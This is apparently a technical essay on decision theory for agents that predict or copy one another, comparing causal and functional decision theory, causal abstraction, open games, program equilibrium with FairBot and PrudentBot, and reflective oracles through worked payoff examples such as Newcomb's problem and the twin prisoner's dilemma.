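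Lorenz and Tull themselves merge identical boxes in an example about drug doses with three parallel worlds, where they replace two copies of a deterministic function with one copy whose output goes to both places. This is safe because they have already made their interventions. In Mary's case, we also have to intervene before merging the two copies of f_X. If we merged them first, replacing the merged box with the constant 1 would give her an aspirin on both nights, which contradicts the observation that she didn't take one.

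An experiment can't show which diagram is right for the twins because the experimenter must first decide whether to edit one twin's code or both. An experiment couldn't settle the deviation map for the same reason. Causal decision theorists choose the second diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this breaks too many connections. An agent who reasons this way about a perfect predictor has to imagine the predictor failing exactly when the agent decides, and they call this an impossible intervention.

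### Coarser and finer descriptions

The labels and boxes in a diagram also depend on how much detail the modeller includes. *Causal abstraction* is the study of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Researchers use it, for example, to relate a neural network to a simpler model that people can understand. Do a detailed model and a coarse model of the same agent give the same result for the action it doesn't take?

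Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, give a general test. A map τ translates detailed values into coarse ones. Each question we can ask of a model is a *query*, such as the result of a certain intervention. A detailed query Q_L and the corresponding coarse query Q_H are consistent if:

τ(Q_L(x)) = Q_H(τ(x))

In words, we get the same answer whether we translate before or after asking the question. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) apply a condition of this kind to interventions. If a coarse model treats several detailed values of a variable as one, setting the variable to any of them must give the same probabilities for the coarse results.

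The agent in the earlier example takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, and must then pay $20 for a reset. In a detailed model, taking the $10 while undamaged has a payoff of 10, and taking it while damaged has a payoff of −10. A coarse model that treats both as "takes the $10" fails the condition because their payoffs differ. What the agent would get by taking the $10 is not determined until we say whether it is damaged.

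We can test the twins' diagrams in the same way. Englberger and Dhami allow a coarse model to merge two variables, or to delete one that doesn't directly affect two different variables. Suppose the detailed model has a variable for the shared program. We can't delete it, because it directly affects both twins' moves. We can merge the two moves into one variable with four values, (C, C), (C, D), (D, C) and (D, D). But we can't reduce these to a single choice between C and D, because if (C, D) counted as C, the first twin's payoff from C would be 2 for (C, C) and 0 for (C, D).

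Lorenz and Tull's framework also allows a weaker relation, in which only some of the detailed queries need a coarse counterpart. If we include only interventions that give both twins the same move, the coarse model, which has a single choice, satisfies this relation. In both models, C gives each twin a payoff of 2 and D gives each twin a payoff of 1. But the coarse model has no query that corresponds to changing only one twin's move. Whether it is a correct summary therefore depends on which interventions the modeller wants to ask about, and the theory of abstraction does not determine these.

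Models that match on every intervention can also differ on counterfactuals. Models 1 and 2 for Mary's headache both refine the same stochastic model of aspirin and headaches and match it on every intervention on aspirin, but one gives her a counterfactual probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. Lorenz and Tull treat counterfactual abstraction as a separate case, in which counterfactuals are among the queries that must match.

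Their paper also defines a stricter kind of abstraction, which matches the models' components as well as their answers to queries. In the simplest version, each box of the coarse model equals a diagram of boxes in the detailed one. Even this kind of abstraction doesn't single out one of the twins' two diagrams. Both diagrams denote the same map, so a single coarse box that outputs both moves equals either one. That coarse box also contains no separate box for one twin that we could replace.

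## Intervening on the decision procedure instead of the action

Replacing the box for an agent's action leaves the program that produced the action unchanged. *Functional decision theory* makes the replacement one step earlier, at the program's output. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's decision process as a fixed mathematical function, and their agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. When the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines everything else that depends on the function changing.

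They describe the contrast with causal decision theory in terms of types and tokens. The word "tree" printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. A causal decision theorist changes a token, the action one body performs at one moment, while a functional decision theorist changes the type and therefore every token of it.

### The formula and what it recommends

The agent starts with a probability distribution P, an observation x, and a graph G that shows which variables depend on which. Let V be its payoff. For a causal decision theorist, G contains causal links only, and the rule is:

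CDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

For a functional decision theorist, G also contains logical and mathematical links. Let F be the variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever the formula below returns when given P, G and x. The rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

The agent's model therefore includes a variable for the calculation the agent is carrying out. This isn't circular, because the agent only has to name the calculation's output, which it can do by quining, without knowing its value. The functional rule also uses the observation x to select which variable to set, instead of conditioning on x as the causal rule does.

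In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Setting F to "one box" makes the agent take one box and makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1000 = 990. Setting F to "two boxes" gives 0.01 × 1001 + 0.99 × 1 = 11. Conditioning on the action gives the same two numbers, but only if both actions have positive probability, whereas the functional calculation still works for an agent that is certain to take one box.

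Such an agent is also nearly certain that the opaque box is full, yet it doesn't take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can't imagine taking both without imagining a different output of F, and that a different output would have led to a different prediction.

The theory agrees with causal decision theory about the smoking lesion. The gene doesn't compute the agent's decision, so G has no arrow from F to cancer. With the earlier figures, smoking is worth −499 and not smoking −500.

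For the copies in the prisoner's dilemma, G has one node for the program's output and an arrow from it to each player's move. Setting F to C produces (C, C) and a payoff of 2, and setting it to D produces (D, D) and a payoff of 1, so each copy cooperates. The replica map gives the same values. They depend on the choice to draw the graph with one output node instead of two.

### A node for each decision rule

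*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates what is distinctive about functional decision theory into two parts. An ordinary causal graph has a node for the decision D. A *mechanised* graph adds a node D̃ for the *decision rule*, which determines what the agent does after each possible observation. Every other variable gets a similar node for the mechanism that produces it.

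In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule D̃ to the decision D and to the mechanism behind the prediction. The prediction therefore changes when we set D̃ but not when we set D. The predictor studied the rule before the agent acted, so no signal has to travel back in time.

The twins' graph depends on what we mean by changing a rule. Both twins have the same source code, which a compiler turns into a working program for each. We could change the result of one compilation, which affects one twin, or change how the code compiles wherever it occurs, which affects both. MacDermott and colleagues call a model with the first kind of intervention *physical* and a model with the second *logical-causal*. In their view, a causal model is well defined only once we have specified how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it, and "change the agent's policy" leaves this unspecified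 for twins.

They classify decision theories by whether they condition or intervene, in which kind of model, and on which node. An *updateful* theory selects D and conditions on what the agent has observed, while an *updateless* theory selects D̃ and doesn't condition on the observation. The table gives the six combinations and what each recommends. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees that the second box is full before choosing. The predictor filled that box only if it expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full.

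| Theory | Operation | Newcomb | Transparent | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Condition on D and the observation | one box | two boxes | C |
| Causal | Set D, condition on the observation, physical model | two boxes | two boxes | D |
| Updateful functional | Set D, condition on the observation, logical-causal model | one box | two boxes | C |
| Updateless evidential | Condition on D̃ | one box | one box | C |
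| Updateless causal | Set D̃, physical model | one box | one box | D |
| Functional | Set D̃, logical-causal model | one box | one box | C |

Only the last column requires logical dependence. An updateless causal theorist takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor physically examined the rule, but still defects against a twin. Choosing a rule instead of an action is therefore not enough to make copies cooperate.

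Updatelessness explains the stranger prescriptions of functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent that sees a full second box takes only that box, leaving the 1 unit in the other. If the second box is empty, the agent takes both. With a 99% accurate predictor, this agent's expected payoff before it sees the boxes is 990.01, compared with 11 for an agent that always takes both.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost the victim $1,000,000 if released. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 for his silence, but only if he predicts that the victim will pay. Someone who always refuses gets the letter only when the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, so refusing is the better rule if that happens less than once in a thousand times. But a refuser who has received the letter is in one of those rare cases and loses $1,000,000.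 Whether to judge her by her rule or by her situation is a separate dispute from the one about twins, and a person could accept the theory's answer to one but not the other.

### Where the graph comes from

An evidential decision theorist can learn what she needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. A causal decision theorist can, at least in principle, run a randomised trial that assigns actions to similar agents in a way no predictor could have foreseen. MacDermott and colleagues find no comparable method for functional decision theory and call this its epistemic problem. There is no known procedure for finding out how the world would look if some code compiled differently everywhere, although we can often imagine it. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe discovering such dependencies as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

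MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a substitute. It needs only observed correlations between rules and outcomes, and it seems to differ from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers regard as doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. The suggestion is practical for a designer comparing many agents with different rules. It helps less with an agent that knows its own rule, because the agent would have to condition on having a rule it is certain it doesn't have.

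### Fixing a rule in a game

The graphs so far have one decision-maker and treat the twin's or predictor's behaviour as part of the environment. A *causal game* is a causal graph with several players, in which some nodes are decisions and others are payoffs. The players select their own decision rules, usually as best responses to each other. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) show how to build every intervention on such a game from four operations: fixing an ordinary variable such as an action, fixing a mechanism such as a decision rule, adding a variable, and removing one.

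With several players, we also have to specify which players know about an intervention before they choose. Earlier work allowed an intervention to be visible either to everyone or to no one. Mishra and colleagues let each player see any subset of the interventions, and prove that a sequence of the four operations can represent every such arrangement.

Their treatment of commitment shows why visibility matters. A leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R, with these payoffs, the leader's first:

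| | Follower: L | Follower: R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| **B** | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |

The leader gets 1 more from T than from B in either column, so the only equilibrium is (T, L), where the leader gets 2. If we fix the leader's rule at B and the follower knows, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the follower doesn't know, the follower stays with L and the leader gets 1. The leader can do better still by committing to play T with probability ⅔. The follower is then indifferent between L and R, and if the follower chooses R, the leader's expected payoff is 3⅔.

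Commitment doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the column player still defects after learning that the row player's rule is fixed at C. Unlike a copy, which would share that rule, the column player reacts to it.

Mishra and colleagues don't discuss copies, but their definitions can represent them. Fixing a mechanism can mean replacing the way a player selects a rule, including what the selection depends on. We can therefore link the copies by replacing the column player's best response with the instruction "use the row player's rule". The modeller has to add this link, but once it is there, fixing the row player's rule at C gives (C, C) and fixing it at D gives (D, D).

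### One strategy in two places

Open games have a more direct way to share a strategy. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) builds a game in two stages. The first stage produces an *arena*, which contains the play and coplay functions but no preferences. Strategies enter the arena on one set of wires and rewards leave it on another. The second stage gives each player a selection function.

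Between the stages, the modeller can *reparametrise* the arena by attaching a pair of functions to these wires. One maps a new set of strategies to the arena's strategies, and the other maps the arena's rewards to rewards for the new strategies. This can link decisions that are far apart in the game. *Regrouping* gives two decisions to the same player, who may still choose differently in each. *Cloning* copies a single move into both places.

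Capucci and colleagues use cloning for hidden information. Suppose the second player in a game can't see the first player's move. The game tree has one position for each move the first player might have made, and the second player must make the same move in all of them. A copied wire enforces this. They state a theorem that games built this way have the same Nash equilibria as the original trees.

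They clone moves only within one player's decisions. Applying the method to the prisoner's dilemma between copies is a new construction, not a published one. We start with an arena that contains two separate decisions, treat both as positions of one player, and attach:

- m ↦ (m, m), which sends the chosen move to both positions;
- (r₁, r₂) ↦ r₁, which returns the first position's payoff.

The player now faces the function m ↦ q₁(m, m), where q₁ is the first position's payoff in the table. This function gives 2 for C and 1 for D, so argmax selects C. A deviation from C to D changes both moves but only one strategy. The next table compares this with other ways of assigning the two positions.

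| Who chooses | What the player compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, one move each | Own payoff, with the other's move fixed | (D, D) |
| One player, two independent moves, first position's payoff | (C, C) 2, (C, D) 0, (D, C) 3, (D, D) 1 | (D, C) |
| One player, two independent moves, total payoff | (C, C) 4, (C, D) 3, (D, C) 3, (D, D) 2 | (C, C) |
| One player, one move copied to both positions | C 2, D 1 | (C, C) |

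The second row shows that copies cooperate because their moves must match, not because one player controls both positions. A selfish player with two independent moves would have the second position cooperate while the first exploits it. Copying rules out that option, but it also prevents a Nash test from checking whether one twin would gain by defecting alone, because no strategy in the cloned game corresponds to that deviation.

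Cloning avoids the associativity problem we had when we applied the replica map pair by pair. In that example, each of three players could lose 1 to give each of the others 2. We can join the three decisions into an arena in any order and then copy one move into all three. Each position gets 3 if the move is C and 0 if it is D, so all three cooperate. If only the first two share a move, they cooperate and the third defects, again regardless of how we grouped the decisions.

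This works because the modeller attaches the selection functions last. Capucci and colleagues warn that most operations on arenas don't carry over to finished games, since a pair of separate preferences isn't a joint preference. If a component arrives with its selection functions already attached, the modeller can't later declare that one of its players is a copy of another player.

Cloning can also handle copies that see different things, if we copy the whole strategy instead of the move. In the earlier example, where the first twin sees a red light and the second a blue one, a shared strategy assigns a move to each colour:

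| Shared strategy | First twin's payoff | Second twin's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C on red, D on blue | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D on red, C on blue | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The payoff is now a function of the strategy, whereas it couldn't be a function of the move. But the twins' payoffs differ, so the modeller has to choose which one the shared strategy should maximise. If it is the first twin's, argmax selects "D on red, C on blue". If a fair coin decides which twin sees which light and the strategy maximises the average payoff, argmax selects "always C".

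The same example is a problem for the functional formula. The outputs on red and on blue are separate variables, and the first twin sets only the output on red. Unless G links the two, the second twin's move stays fixed, D is worth 1 more than C, and both twins defect because they see different colours. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy at once. They expect the difference to matter only in problems with several agents, and this is one. Even in that version, someone must specify whose payoff counts.

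### What counts as the same computation

In each of these frameworks, the modeller has already decided that two parts of the world run the same program. Soares and Fallenstein, who favour this approach, ask how an agent can recognise its own algorithm when the other player's version is written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured.

None of the obvious criteria for "the same computation" works. If it means the same code, a copy translated into another programming language doesn't count. If it means the same output this time, a machine that can only print C counts as a copy of any agent that cooperates, and when the agent considers defecting, it would wrongly assume that the machine would defect too. Requiring the same output on every possible input excludes the machine, but it also excludes a program that differs from the agent's only on one input that neither will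 ever receive. There is also no general procedure for determining whether two arbitrary programs meet this requirement.

Even if we could settle which systems are copies, we would still need to know what follows from a false claim about their output. Suppose the program defects because it compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0 and finds defection better in both cases. If it had returned C, 3 might not have been greater than 2, which would affect every other calculation that relies on that comparison. Surgery on the graph avoids this by leaving everything upstream of F unchanged, much as a small miracle leaves the past unchanged. But that only helps once we know which mathematical facts are upstream of which, and Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that the question has a meaningful answer.

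*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that the agent faces the same question before it chooses as after. Before choosing, it asks what will happen if f(x) = c, and afterwards it asks what would have happened if f(x) = c. If f(x) is in fact b, both questions have the same false antecedent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider supposing that the agent used a different function, much as in the proposal of policy-dependent source code, but they find that this does not avoid the difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has examined the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine the predictor responding as if that function had behaved differently.

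Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that doesn't need the graph. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action leads to each one, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. Finding the copies becomes part of the proof. Against a copy, the agent first looks for a proof that C or D yields 3. Such a proof would amount to a proof that the agent doesn't take that action, but the agent would then take it, so a consistent proof system contains no such proof. The agent then finds a proof that C yields 2, and cooperates.

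The same procedure takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. A spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing doesn't change the choice, because the agent stops at the first payoff it can prove, which is 10. Only a spuriously high payoff could mislead the agent, and acting on that payoff would prove it false.

However, the agent needs an oracle that reveals whether a proof exists, and it can't handle chance because it looks for guaranteed payoffs. The procedure also fails when we use it to assess a different program. If a program always returns "low", we can prove that it never returns "medium", so we can also prove that returning "medium" leads to any payoff, including the best one.

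### The reply, and an imperfect copy

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The agent has to answer only questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output, so it doesn't need a theory of every false mathematical claim. People answer such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

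They also argue that causal decision theorists can't consistently object to the impossibility itself, because in a deterministic world an agent's body can perform only one action, just as its function can have only one output. This is a good answer to someone who finds the supposition absurd, but it doesn't supply the missing dependencies. For physical actions, we can at least investigate the dependencies by experiment.

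Restricting the class of claims does help with an exact copy on the same input. It also helps in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. This opponent's definition refers to the agent's output, so we know what to change. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperation is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

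Soares and Fallenstein point out that other algorithms may correlate with the agent's without referring to it. Suppose the agent always cooperates, and its records show that opponents made the same move 80% of the time. Several kinds of opponent would produce those records, and a calculation with the payoffs used throughout gives different values for defecting:

| What the opponents are | Value of C | Value of D | Better |
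|---|---|---|---|
| Copies whose move is reversed 20% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 | C |
| 80% exact copies, 20% programs that always defect | 1.6 | 1.0 | C |
| 50% exact copies, 50% unrelated programs that cooperate 60% of the time | 1.6 | 1.6 | Either |
| Unrelated programs that cooperate 80% of the time | 1.6 | 2.6 | D |

Every row concerns the restricted question that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind: how would the opponent's move change if the agent's algorithm returned D? The match rate doesn't settle this, and the agent's own records can't, because the agent has never defected. Records of other agents that defected against their own near-copies would distinguish the first row from the last. To use them, the agent would have to assume that its opponents are related to it as the defectors' opponents were to the defectors.

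## Players that predict or read one another inside a composed game

A player's surroundings may respond only to her move, or also to the program that produces it. Newcomb's predictor and an identical twin respond to both, and the theories disagree most on these cases. We can state the difference between the two kinds of surroundings as a condition on the continuation.

Let o(s, y) be the outcome when the player runs program s and the rest of the game receives the move y. Usually y is the move that s returns, but a unilateral deviation changes y and leaves s alone. The condition is:

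o(s, y) = o(s′, y) for every move y and all programs s and s′

If this holds, a single function k(y) gives the outcome of each move, whichever program makes it. To find the payoff from a different move y′, we can change only the move, which gives o(s, y′), or install a program s′ that returns y′, which gives o(s′, y′). Both equal k(y′). Causal and functional decision theorists therefore agree on the payoff of each option, and the unilateral test is enough, without anyone having to decide which other systems run the same program. The five-and-ten problem meets the condition because the payoff is whichever bill the agent takes, and the entry game meets it because the incumbent sees only whether the entrant has come in.

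An open game assumes that each player's payoff depends only on the move it makes, not on the program that chose the move, because a continuation has type Y → R and takes only the move as input. Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition. Taking two boxes pays 1001 if the predictor expected the installed program to take one box, and 1 if it expected the program to take two. When the payoff depends on the program in this way, the modeller has to represent that dependence outside the continuation.

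### A player whose goal is to predict

One option is to add the predictor as another player. Its output should match a value that doesn't exist yet, and open games can only partly express this requirement.

The bent wire that carries a payoff back to an earlier player is a *counit*. A *unit* would do the opposite, taking a value arriving from the future and sending it forwards, so that present events could depend on it. Ghani and colleagues note that open games have no units and invite the reader to try to define one. The attempt fails because the play function, P : Σ × X → Y, takes a strategy and an observation as inputs, but not the value in R that comes back from the future. A component with no observation and no choice of strategy sends out the same value every time, so it can't match a future value that varies.

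Bolt, Hedges and Winschel (2018), in *The algebra of predicting agents*, fill the gap with a player who has a choice of strategy and the goal of predicting correctly. The player's selection function is:

fix(k) = the set of all x with x = k(x)

Here x is the prediction, and k(x) is the value the game would return if the player predicted x. The player accepts exactly the predictions that come true when made. Two such players who try to predict each other's choice between A and B play a coordination game, with equilibria at (A, A) and (B, B).

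This player acts as a unit only in equilibrium. Joining a true unit to a counit gives a zigzag wire that is equivalent to a straight one. With the predicting player in place of the unit, the zigzag outputs the prediction regardless of its input, and the equilibrium condition only requires the prediction to be right. Bolt and colleagues tried treating two games as the same if they behave alike in every equilibrium, but replacing a part with an equivalent one could then change the whole game. They attribute this to players considering what would happen if they played a different strategy.

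A small example worked from their definitions shows the effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first player's move travels along a wire to a machine that copies it. She gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. If we replace the wire with the zigzag, which contains a player who predicts her move, the machine copies the prediction instead. The prediction stays fixed while we test her move. If it is C, she gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If it is D, she gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. In the only equilibrium, she defects, the player in the zigzag predicts this correctly, and she gets 1. Replacing the wire with the zigzag therefore changes her move from cooperation to defection, even though both deliver the same move whenever the prediction is correct.

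### Newcomb's problem with a predicting player

We can build Newcomb's problem from the same parts, which is also a worked construction and not a published result. The agent chooses one box or two and uses argmax on the money. The predictor names one box or two and uses fix. The agent cannot see the prediction, so we join the two players with the rule for simultaneous play. The outcome rule gives the agent the payoff from the usual table and sends the agent's move back to the predictor.

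The predictor's continuation returns the agent's current move whatever the predictor predicts, so the predictor accepts only the prediction that matches that move. The agent's continuation keeps the prediction fixed as the agent's move varies.

| Agent's move, prediction | Agent's payoff from one box, two boxes | Agent accepts | Predictor accepts | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, one | 1000, 1001 | two | one | no |
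| one, two | 0, 1 | two | one | no |
| two, one | 1000, 1001 | two | two | no |
| two, two | 0, 1 | two | two | yes |

The only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is correctly predicted two-boxing, which gives the agent a payoff of 1. The first row fails the equilibrium test because its payoff of 1000 is less than the 1001 the agent would get by taking both boxes after a prediction of one. A perfect predictor would never allow that outcome, but in this model accuracy is the predictor's goal and doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent compares. The evidential calculation gave the opposite answer because it excluded cases where the prediction and choice differ before comparing payoffs.

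In the version with transparent boxes, the prediction determines what the agent sees, so the predictor's continuation is the agent's strategy itself. A prediction of one box fills the second box, and a prediction of two leaves it empty. The agent has four strategies:

| Move if full, move if empty | Predictions that come true | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| one, one | one | no |
| one, two | one, two | only with the prediction "two" |
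| two, one | none | no |
| two, two | two | yes |

An agent who sees a full box gets 1001 from taking both and 1000 from taking one, so no profile with a full box is an equilibrium. Both equilibria leave the box empty and pay the agent 1. The second row is the strategy that functional decision theory recommends. Two different predictions about it come true, but only the one that leaves the box empty gives an equilibrium. The third row is a contrarian who always does the opposite of the prediction, so no correct prediction exists.

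### Choosing programs instead of moves

If the surroundings respond to the program, we can make the program the player's move. Suppose the agent first hands over a program, the predictor reads it to decide how to fill the box, and then the program runs. The agent's continuation now maps a one-boxing program to 1000 and a two-boxing program to 1, so argmax selects the one-boxing program. The condition holds again because the predictor responds to the program, which is now the player's move.

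Game theorists have studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and returns C or D. In a *program equilibrium*, neither player would gain by submitting a different program. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the simplest cooperative example CliqueBot and trace it to papers by J. V. Howard, Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1.

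CliqueBot is brittle, since two versions with trivial differences in their code defect against each other. Two programs that each decide by simulating their opponent would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

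1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so PA proves □A → B.
2. In the same way, PA proves □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on their code being the same, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different proof systems. Versions that search only up to some large proof length behave the same way.

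The same theorem led the five-and-ten agent to take the $5. That agent used a true conditional to estimate the value of an action it didn't take. FairBot needs only a true statement about what its opponent actually does.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because it would then prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

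From these results we can fill in the payoffs for the game in which the moves are programs. The numbers are the row player's:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary Nash test applies unchanged. Two PrudentBots are in equilibrium, as are two FairBots or one of each, and this remains true if the players can submit any program. If PA proves only true statements, neither PrudentBot nor FairBot cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can score more than 2 against either. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

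Deviating at this level doesn't require supposing anything impossible, because a player can submit a different program. If both players have submitted PrudentBot and the row player switches to DefectBot, the column player's program stays the same, but the move it returns changes from C to D, and the row player's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Deviations in sequential play work the same way.

### What the running program can ask

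Once the programs are running, the players can't replace them. This isn't a problem for FairBot because it never compares C with D. It searches for a proof about its opponent and follows its rule, which whoever submitted it has already compared with other rules. A program that tried to choose its move by computing what it would get if it returned D would be in the same position as the five-and-ten agent, with its own code and its opponent's both given.

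PrudentBot does check one hypothetical, which is how its opponent would treat DefectBot. This replaces PrudentBot with a different program instead of changing the output of PrudentBot's own code, so it has a straightforward answer. Barasz and colleagues study *modal agents*, whose moves depend only on which statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. They prove that a modal agent needs some check of this kind to cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. If an agent considered only how the opponent treats the agent itself, and it cooperated with FairBot, PA would prove that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with it, so it couldn't tell them apart.

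But PrudentBot's designers chose DefectBot as the stand-in, and other opponents' moves depend on other behavior. TrollBot cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently towards some modal opponent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. No program does best against every opponent, and Barasz and colleagues found no satisfying weaker sense in which one is optimal. They also decline to conclude that rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, since their setting assumes computations that may be impossibly long and a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

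### Predictions that cannot all be right

The contrarian in the transparent Newcomb problem made every prediction wrong. Two players can do the same to each other in matching pennies, where the first wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. Ghani and colleagues obtain this game by pairing a player who uses fix with one who accepts only predictions that turn out wrong.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies this to deterministic programs that know each other's code. If the first program shows heads and the second can predict it, the second shows tails. But if the first can predict that, it shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. Every other starting assumption also leads to a contradiction, so the programs cannot both be perfect predictors that act on their predictions.

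Programs that search for proofs avoid the contradiction because they fail to predict each other. In a version of FairBot for this game, worked out here from the definitions, the first program shows heads if PA proves that the second shows heads, and otherwise tails. The second shows tails if PA proves that the first shows heads, and otherwise heads. PA could prove that the second shows heads only by proving that the second's search fails, and it can't prove that a search for a proof fails without proving its own consistency. So neither program finds a proof. The first shows tails, the second shows heads, and the first loses even though its opponent's move was fully determined.

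Randomisation restores a solution in which the players do predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer by itself. A program may ask it whether another program returns 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program asks whether it will return 1 with probability greater than ½, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. A definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed. A fixed-point theorem shows that some oracle meets all these requirements at once.

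An agent with two actions can use the oracle to find out which has the higher expected payoff. In matching pennies, this means each player asks whether the other is more likely to show heads. If the second player were more likely to show heads, the first would always show heads, but then the second would always show tails, which is a contradiction. The only consistent answers have both players showing heads with probability exactly ½. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. Choosing an oracle therefore implicitly chooses an equilibrium.

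The paper presents this as a foundation for game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the environment. The agents do predict one another without any special treatment. Their counterfactuals, however, are still an input. The world is a program W(), and the construction assumes a second program W_A(a), which returns what would happen if agent A took action a. The only link between them is:

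W() = W_A(A())

This equation constrains W_A only at the action the agent actually takes. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the $5 satisfies it whatever value W_A gives for the $10. For deterministic twins, whose world runs the same program twice, the equation holds whether W_A replaces one of the two calls or both. For games, Fallenstein and colleagues use the usual map for unilateral deviations, which replaces one player's action and leaves the others' programs in place, and their agents would defect against a twin.

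*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. A computer can approximate everything in the class with guesses that converge on the right answer, although it can't compute how close a guess is. In a known game that repeats forever, players who best respond in this way come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. They can do so even in an unknown game if they use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy. These results concern prediction and convergence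 to Nash equilibrium, so they don't provide a different rule for deviations.

### Agents that respond to each other's policies

Treating a player's program as their move restores the condition only if nobody predicts which program the player will submit. If someone does, the same problem arises one level up, in the choice of program. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes the resulting hierarchy. Diffractor objects that argmax treats a player's choice as independent of an opponent who may be able to read the player's mind.

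A player at the lowest level simply acts. At the second level, she reacts to the opponent's action. At the third, she looks at how the opponent reacts and picks an action to exploit it. In Chicken, for example, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A third-level player throws her steering wheel out of the window because the other driver will see this and swerve. At the fourth level, she picks a way of reacting that gives the opponent an incentive to behave well.

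*My take on higher-order game theory*, a follow-up by Nisan, gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma. A player commits to cooperating with 51% of the opponent's probability of cooperating. With the payoffs used throughout, the opponent's expected payoff rises from 1 if it never cooperates to 1.02 if it always does. The opponent therefore always cooperates, and the committed player gets 2.49.

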